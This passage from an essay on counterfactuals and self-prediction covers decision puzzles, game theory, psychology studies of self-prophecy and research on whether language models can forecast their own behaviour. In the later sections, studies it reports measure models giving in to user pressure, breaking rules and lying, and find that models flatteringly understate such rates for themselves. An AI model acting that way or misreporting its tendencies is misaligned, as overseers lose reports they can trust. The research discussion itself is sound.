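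Critics reply that the player could learn about Omega from reliable witnesses without having faced such a choice. She would then understand this one request, and whether to pay would still be an open question. They also object that the average includes the case where the coin landed heads. Someone who doesn't care about that case, because it didn't happen, has no reason to care about the average.

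Whether or not the advice is good, Demski's remark implies that a learner with no settled way of handling such requests has no policy for Omega to find in its past behavior. Omega would have to follow the learner's first thoughts about a strange request, and those may depend on which consideration occurs to the learner first.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Supporters of paying have looked for a case where a player who ignores the other side of the coin does badly by her own standards. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega tosses a coin, tells the player how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Omega then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

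| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

Once the coin has landed, a player who considers only what her payment can cause refuses on both sides and gets nothing. A player who always pays gets $9,900 however it lands, so she collects the reward herself and benefits from the policy even if she cares only about what actually happens.

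One objection is that a player who hears "heads" would do best to refuse now and be someone who would have paid on tails, which is worth $10,000. This combination is possible because a procedure can respond differently to heads and tails. But the player can't choose it by the reasoning that recommends it. If she refuses because the coin has already landed, she would have refused on tails for the same reason. If she has a standing reason to treat tails differently, she would have lost $100 if the coin had landed tails.

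A stronger objection is that the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't support paying in counterfactual mugging. In the dilemma, the player can take her paying now as a sign that she would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and so expect to receive $10,000. This is much like the reason for one-boxing. In counterfactual mugging, she gets nothing for paying once the coin has landed tails, so someone could consistently pay in the dilemma and refuse the mugger.

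This objection seems right. The case does show that it can be a mistake to ignore a response just because nobody will ask for it. How much the player can infer about that response depends on how similar the two requests are. If Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, she might pay the smaller sum and still be unsure whether she would have paid the larger one.

### Moves that nobody makes

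Ordinary games also depend on choices that players never get to make. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno, 2020) quotes Robert Aumann's remark that a player must consider "what other people would do if you did something different". Aumann concludes that we can't discuss rational decisions without counterfactuals.

Bonanno disagrees, and argues that a deliberating agent needs only material conditionals. His example is Bob, a guest in an Italian hotel who wants a hot shower. One tap is marked "c", which Bob wrongly takes to stand for "cold" (it stands for *caldo*, "hot"). He therefore believes that if he turns on the other tap, he will get hot water. Bonanno reads this belief as a material conditional. This works because Bob, like the nonrealist's agent, is still deliberating and thinks he might turn on either tap.

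The model also has to include the outcome of each combination of plumbing and tap. In a game, the rival's responses take the place of the plumbing. So even with the simpler kind of "if", a player still needs a view about how her rival would respond to each move, as part of her picture of the world.

In Fourny's example, a baker named Peter can hand Mary a loaf, and she can then pay for it or walk away. If Peter keeps the loaf, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1. If she walks away, he gets −1 and she gets 2. Game theorists usually reason backwards from the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she wouldn't pay. Peter therefore keeps the loaf. His choice depends on what Mary would have decided, even though she never gets to decide.

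If Mary's choice would have been open, Peter can instead use the chance that she would pay, as in Professor Procrastinate's case, and hand over the loaf if that chance is above ½.

Fourny and his colleagues developed a different solution, the *perfect prediction equilibrium*, for players who would predict each other correctly in every possible world. Suppose the outcome were that Mary walks off with the loaf. Peter would have foreseen this and kept it, so this can't be the outcome. Peter can then get either 0 or 1, so he hands over the loaf, and Mary pays. In larger games, this method defines moves only at the points the players actually reach.

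The method relies on claims about what rational players would do in other circumstances, even though it leaves Mary's unreached moves undefined and so looks like game theory for people who deny that there are facts about choices nobody faces. To rule out Mary's walking away without paying, we have to say that Peter would have kept the loaf if he had foreseen it, and he never does foresee it. Mary must also reason like a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, since she already has the loaf when she decides to pay for it.

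An unexpected move may show that a player isn't the kind of player her rival took her for, which raises the question of which of the rival's beliefs survive. In *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (2011), Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson suppose that players give weight to a series of hypotheses of the form "everyone reasons backwards correctly over the last *k* moves". An unexpected move five moves from the end refutes the hypotheses for *k* = 5 and above. Those for smaller *k* survive, so everyone still expects correct play from then on, and the surprising move gains nothing. If the players had believed only that everyone reasons correctly throughout the game, the surprise would have left them with no basis for prediction. How a player would respond at an unreached point can therefore depend on beliefs that normal play would never have revealed.

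### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some repeated games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, her opponent sees what she does and may change his own behavior. If he does, her prediction is out of date. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability she assigns to his next action differs substantially from its actual probability.

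Matching pennies helps show why this happens. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose a win with heads is worth 1.03 to Ann and a win with tails is worth 1. If she expects Ben to show heads with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 1.03*q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. These are equal only if *q* is 1/2.03, or about 0.493. For any other forecast, one choice is better, and she makes it. Ben is in the same position, and Ann doesn't know his payoffs.

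Unless a forecast exactly equals one of these values, both players choose a definite side. They can't both have predicted the other's choice correctly, because if Ann knows which side Ben will show, she shows the same one, and if Ben knows which side Ann will show, he shows the other. If the payoffs were common knowledge, each player could calculate the probabilities that would make the other indifferent, but they can't do this when the payoffs are private.

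*The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls the result an "uncertainty principle" and adds that even infinitely many repetitions don't help if the players start out uncertain enough about each other's payoffs. But the result is about what players can learn from each other's actions. It doesn't imply that there is no fact about how likely Ben is to show heads next, and a silent onlooker who knew both players' payoffs and learning rules could calculate that probability.

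### Whether counterfactuals improve a prediction

Smedes might want to know what Curley would have done for $20,000 so that he can add the answer to his records and use it to predict what the next mayor will do. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the answer would be useless to a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who has every hypothesis in mind and sees everything that follows from each.

In their model, the reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight and discards those that the evidence refutes. Suppose two hypotheses remain after Smedes's dealings with Curley: that mayors of Boston take any bribe above $15,000, and that they take any bribe above $18,000. Both imply that Curley would have taken $20,000, so Smedes adds this to his records as if he had seen it happen. But the new record refutes neither hypothesis, so his predictions about the next mayor stay the same.

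If he also gave some weight to the hypothesis that mayors hold out for at least $30,000, he could no longer be certain that Curley would have accepted. He could add only that Curley would have either accepted or refused, which rules out nothing. In general, he can safely add only what all his remaining hypotheses about the case allow.

This result concerns prediction. To decide what to offer Curley, Smedes still needs to know how Curley would respond to various sums. The result also doesn't establish whether there is a fact about how he would respond, because the model describes only how a reasoner forms and revises beliefs. Those beliefs can change long after the occasion has passed. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, John studies for an exam instead of going to a party. When we hear that he failed, we become more confident that he would have failed if he had gone to the party.

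Di Tillio and colleagues suggest some reasons why real people, who aren't logically omniscient, think about counterfactuals anyway. Some counterfactuals may be left over from earlier decisions, when people had to compare options they didn't end up taking. Others bring in extra assumptions, much as statisticians fill in missing data. This can improve a prediction when evidence is scarce, but people can also fill in history to suit political opinions they already hold. Finally, a counterfactual question can bring to mind a hypothesis the reasoner had missed. When Smedes asks himself whether Curley would have taken $20,000, it may occur to him for the first time that a mayor can find a bribe insulting, and he can use that when he deals with the next mayor.

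## How well people and language models say what they would do

If Smedes asked Curley what he would have done for $20,000, Curley's answer might be a forecast or a decision made on the spot, and it would sound the same either way. Psychologists try to tell the two apart by asking only one of two groups what they would do, then putting both groups in the situation.

### Sherman's students

The psychologist S. J. Sherman published the first experiments of this kind in 1980. In one, he asked students at Indiana University to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 48% said they would. Of the students who made a prediction, 31% agreed when they later received the actual request, compared with only 4% of students who received it without predicting first.

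In his other two experiments, the students had to write an essay against their own opinions or sing the national anthem over the telephone. Most predicted that they would refuse, and making the prediction made them more likely to refuse. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, list Sherman's results (the first three rows below) with those of later experiments:

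| Action | Did it without predicting | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to write the essay | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Singing the anthem | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Agreeing to collect for charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Voting in the 1984 presidential election | 62% | 100% | 87% |
| Not cheating on a take-home quiz | 29% | 59% | 51% |
| Visiting their health club in the next week | 7% | 61% | 14% |
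| Pledging money to their old college | 46% | 53% | 46% |

The charity students' prediction was 44 percentage points above the rate at which the other group agreed, and the students who made it then agreed at a rate 27 points above that group's. The remaining 17 points were ordinary overestimation. If the students had had a fixed disposition to refuse and had merely flattered themselves when Sherman asked, predicting would have changed nothing, and about 4% of both groups would have agreed. With the essay and the anthem, hardly any error was left, at least in the group totals. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing", because his students predicted fairly well what they would do after being asked, though not what they would have done otherwise.

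There could still have been a fact beforehand about how each student would respond. Like the woman in the restaurant, a student could have had one settled response to an unexpected request and another to a request that followed a prediction. The experiment is evidence only against a disposition that doesn't change when the student is asked to make a prediction.

Spangenberg and Greenwald noticed that the effect appears mainly when people can't confidently predict their behavior from past experience, which is also when we would expect their responses to be unsettled. In a minor election in Washington State, asking people whether they would vote clearly raised turnout only among those with a middling voting record. The college's former students had all received its appeals before, and asking them for a prediction had no effect on the group as a whole. Of those who predicted that they wouldn't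 give, 93% didn't. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict themselves better when they attend to their past record and standing dispositions. The former students had such a record to consult, but probably few of Sherman's students had ever sung the anthem to a stranger on the telephone.

### How large the effect is

Sherman's samples were small. The charity experiment had 91 students in two groups of about the same size, so the 4% who agreed in the group that made no prediction were about two people.

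There is reason to be cautious about the voting result. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 students the night before the election. All 32 students they asked for a prediction said they would vote, and more of them did than in the group they didn't ask. Greenwald and colleagues noted that the difference only just passed the usual test of statistical significance and failed a stricter version. According to van Steen (2016), in *The Question-Behaviour Effect*, Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the procedure in 2003, found no significant increase in voting, and attributed the original finding to small samples or chance.

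Reviews that pool many experiments report the *standardized difference*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Sherman's charity result is about 0.75 on this scale. Van Steen pooled 55 comparisons and got 0.26. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and got 0.24. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 0.15. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise that to about 61%, and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 57%.

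The most serious doubt comes from *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 43 trials with more than 100,000 participants. It found that asking questions had an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 53%. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked, the effect was −0.02, with a margin of error that included zero. It was 0.09 in the other 37.

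The registered trials differed from Sherman's experiments, however. The five most recent ones gave people questionnaires about things like their attitudes, intentions or drinking habits, rather than just asking for a prediction. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 for asking people to predict what they would do, but only 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero, for asking what they intended to do. An average near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. Van Steen gave people vouchers for a free bowl of fruit or vegetables. Asking them beforehand whether they would eat fruit and vegetables made them more likely to use the voucher, but asking whether they would eat five portions a day made them less likely to use it.

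The reviews give little support to the idea that asking has the most effect when people are inexperienced. In Wood and colleagues' review, the effect of asking was 0.26 for people with no experience of the behavior and 0.14 for people with a lot. The difference is in the direction Spangenberg and Greenwald would expect, but it could easily be due to chance, and only nine tests involved very experienced people.

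It would help to know why asking people to predict an action affects whether they do it. One explanation is that the question brings to mind an attitude the person already holds, which makes her more likely to act on it. If so, her response was partly settled before anyone asked. Sherman thought instead that people who predict an action imagine themselves doing it and connect it with reasons for doing it, which is closer to forming a new disposition. Wood and colleagues tested both explanations and a third, that people act as they predicted to avoid feeling inconsistent. They found little support for any of the three.

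Asking people to predict what they will do probably does change what they do sometimes, but usually much less than it did in Sherman's experiments. Most of the error in people's answers seems to be misreporting. For example, 61% of the health-club members expected to go in the following week. Asking may have raised attendance from 7% to 14%, though that difference wasn't statistically significant, and 14% is still 47 points below the share who expected to go.

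### A model that predicts its own answers

Curley can't face the same offer both with and without having been asked about it first, so psychologists have to compare people who were asked with people who weren't. Researchers don't need a second group to study a *language model*, a program that produces text in response to a text called a *prompt*. They can ask the model how it would answer a certain prompt, then enter that prompt in a new conversation that contains no trace of the question. If its prediction and its answer don't match, the question can't have caused the mismatch by changing the model.

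Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this method in an early study, *Looking Inward*. One prompt was "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model answered "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be, so the correct forecast was "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They also asked whether the model would reply with an even number, and whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

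At first the models did about as well at predicting their own behavior as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not among those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

To check whether a model learns to predict its own behavior from the examples alone, as an outsider could, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behavior as Llama had been trained on. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior correctly 36.6% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted its own correctly 49.4% of the time. Binder and colleagues concluded that each model had *privileged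 access* to facts about itself, which an outsider with the same examples lacks.

In a further experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a third model, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model may simulate its answer and then read off the property they asked about. This would resemble a person answering a hypothetical question by deciding what to do, except that the model needn't form a new disposition.

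The models succeeded only at predicting short answers. They couldn't beat the simple guessing rule at predicting how long a response would be, whether a film review they wrote would be favorable, or what they would name the main character of a story. We would expect this if they rely on simulation, because a whole story is too long to work out internally before replying. Similarly, the accountant may have to write her letter to find out what its last paragraph would advise.

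Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Whether outsiders can predict a model just as well

The main criticism of this early result is that similarity between models could explain the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. Every model resembles itself most, and these researchers found no advantage beyond what that resemblance would explain. Similarity could also explain the experiment in which GPT-4o's behavior changed, since the altered model is more like itself than like its earlier version. The 2026 paper accepts that models predict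 themselves better than they predict others, but not that they do it by being aware of how they work.

This criticism matters if we want to know whether models introspect. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should be able to report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information. The criticism matters less if we want to know whether the forecasts describe something that is already there, since a forecast is still correct when it comes true because the forecaster is very similar to its subject.

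Two newer studies disagree about whether the advantage exists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using true-or-false claims about their behavior. Training improved the forecasts considerably, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tested how much a model's explanations of its behavior help a separate model predict that behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to the reasoning it writes before answering, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write out such reasoning.

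The broadest test so far is in Blandfort and Pawar (2026), *Strangers to Themselves*. They gave twelve models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, nine tests of behavior such as giving in to pressure from a user, breaking rules and lying. They measured how often each model did these things in many situations and compared these rates with forecasts from various sources. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 that they are unrelated.

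| Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
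| Average of what other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
| Average of what other models actually did | 0.53 |

At each level of information, asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly answer from a general theory of how AI systems behave. The newest and largest models did not do clearly better, though a small improvement is within the margin of error.

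On one test, which measured how well the models answered questions in different subjects, there was almost nothing distinctive about each model to predict, because they mostly did badly on the same subjects. But on tests of whether a model keeps to a policy while carrying out a task, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and self-forecasts still did badly. Those low scores may partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to foresee a long interaction, since the model saw only how each one began.

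Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder's models did better because the second character of one short answer depends on a computation the model can carry out while making the forecast. No single computation shows how often a model gives way to users across hundreds of situations. A person asked how often she loses her temper has a similar problem, but she may remember some occasions, whereas a model normally has no record of its earlier conversations.

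Training a model on a record of its own behavior can change that behavior and make the record out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own measured behavior. The models learned to predict what they had been trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described their earlier behavior. To be accurate, a model would need a record that is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after the model has learned it. Binder and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when training slightly changed Llama's behavior, so they used the new behavior to train GPT-4o, the model competing with Llama to predict it.

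Together, these studies make it likely that a trained model can often report simple features of a short answer it would give. Researchers still dispute whether it does this better than a well-informed outsider. Its descriptions of how it tends to behave across many situations seem to add little to what we could learn by observing similar models.

### How the wording changes the answer

Blandfort and Pawar also show that forecasts depend on how the question is put. Given the same description, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent when a high rate would look bad. On the test of ability, where a high score looks good, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for the generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests, but it fits what Sherman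 and others found in students, who overestimated how often they would help a charity and underestimated how often they would agree to write an essay they didn't believe in.

The form of the question also made a difference. On one test of dangerous behavior, models denied that they would do such things in any situation. They did better when they had to say which of two situations was more likely to lead them to do it. Across all the tests where Blandfort and Pawar could use this form of question, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking directly. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one question about its record unless its reasoning mode was on.

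A reworded question is a different input to a language model, so the model can answer two wordings differently and still have a settled response to each. But the differences make it harder to say which answer, if any, reflects what the model "would do". Changing only the wording can shift a reported rate by more than asking people to predict their behavior usually shifts that behavior.

### Many answers to the same prompt

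Unlike a person, a language model can also show the probabilities behind its answer. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. A setting called *temperature* controls how it uses these probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely piece, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. At temperature 1, it chooses at random according to the probabilities, so the answers can vary.

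Binder and colleagues ran each of 1,000 prompts 20 times at temperature 1. In their example, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so a perfect self-forecast would give a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". After training to predict itself, Llama's probabilities on one set of animal prompts were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 23.0 before training. When GPT-4o forecast Llama's answers instead, the average error was 21.3 points. Llama's improvement is surprising because its training had included only the most likely answers, not their probabilities. The improvement was smaller for some other kinds of question.

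These repetitions are the closest thing we have to the replays that van Inwagen imagined for Alice. Buchak's worry that the proportions might never settle doesn't arise, because the program draws its answers from definite probabilities. We still need many runs to estimate those probabilities. If the true probability is 0.7, the proportion in a sample of 20 can easily fall anywhere from 50% to 90%.

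Curley's acceptance of $35,000 is a sample of one. It is compatible with a 0.95 chance of accepting, a 0.3 chance, or a settled disposition to accept. We can't repeat the test, because he would remember the first offer. Making the same offer to a thousand mayors would show what proportion accepted, but not Curley's own chance of accepting, and each mayor might have been certain to accept or certain to refuse.

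### What a good forecast shows

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 mayors a 70% probability of accepting a certain bribe, and 700 accept. The forecasts are well calibrated, but at least two explanations fit this record equally well. Every mayor may have had a 0.7 chance of accepting, or 700 may have been certain to accept and 300 certain to refuse, with the forecaster unable to tell them apart.

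Better forecasts can rule out some possibilities. If every mayor had a 0.7 chance of accepting, nobody could expect to be right about more than 70% of them, so getting 90% right would be strong evidence against that. But the same record would fit some mayors having a 0.9 chance of accepting and the others a 0.1 chance. Even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether there is an answer to what each mayor would do, because if each of 1,000 forecasts had a 0.999 chance of coming true, all of them would come true about 37% of the time.

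Even if the answers vary when we repeat the same case, something may still have settled each one. Computers usually make "random" choices with a procedure whose output depends entirely on a starting number, called the seed. Two runs of a model at temperature 1 may give "cat" and "bear" only because they had different seeds, and in principle the same seed would give the same animal again. The 60% then describes how the answers vary across seeds, while the prompt and the seed together settle each answer. Someone who thinks Curley's choice was determined can say the same about any probability we assign to it, with some detail of his brain in place of the seed.

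We can score a forecast only if the situation it describes arises. With a language model, we can usually create that situation by entering the prompt. Smedes could still offer Curley $20,000, but Curley has already taken $35,000, so the offer would not recreate the original situation.
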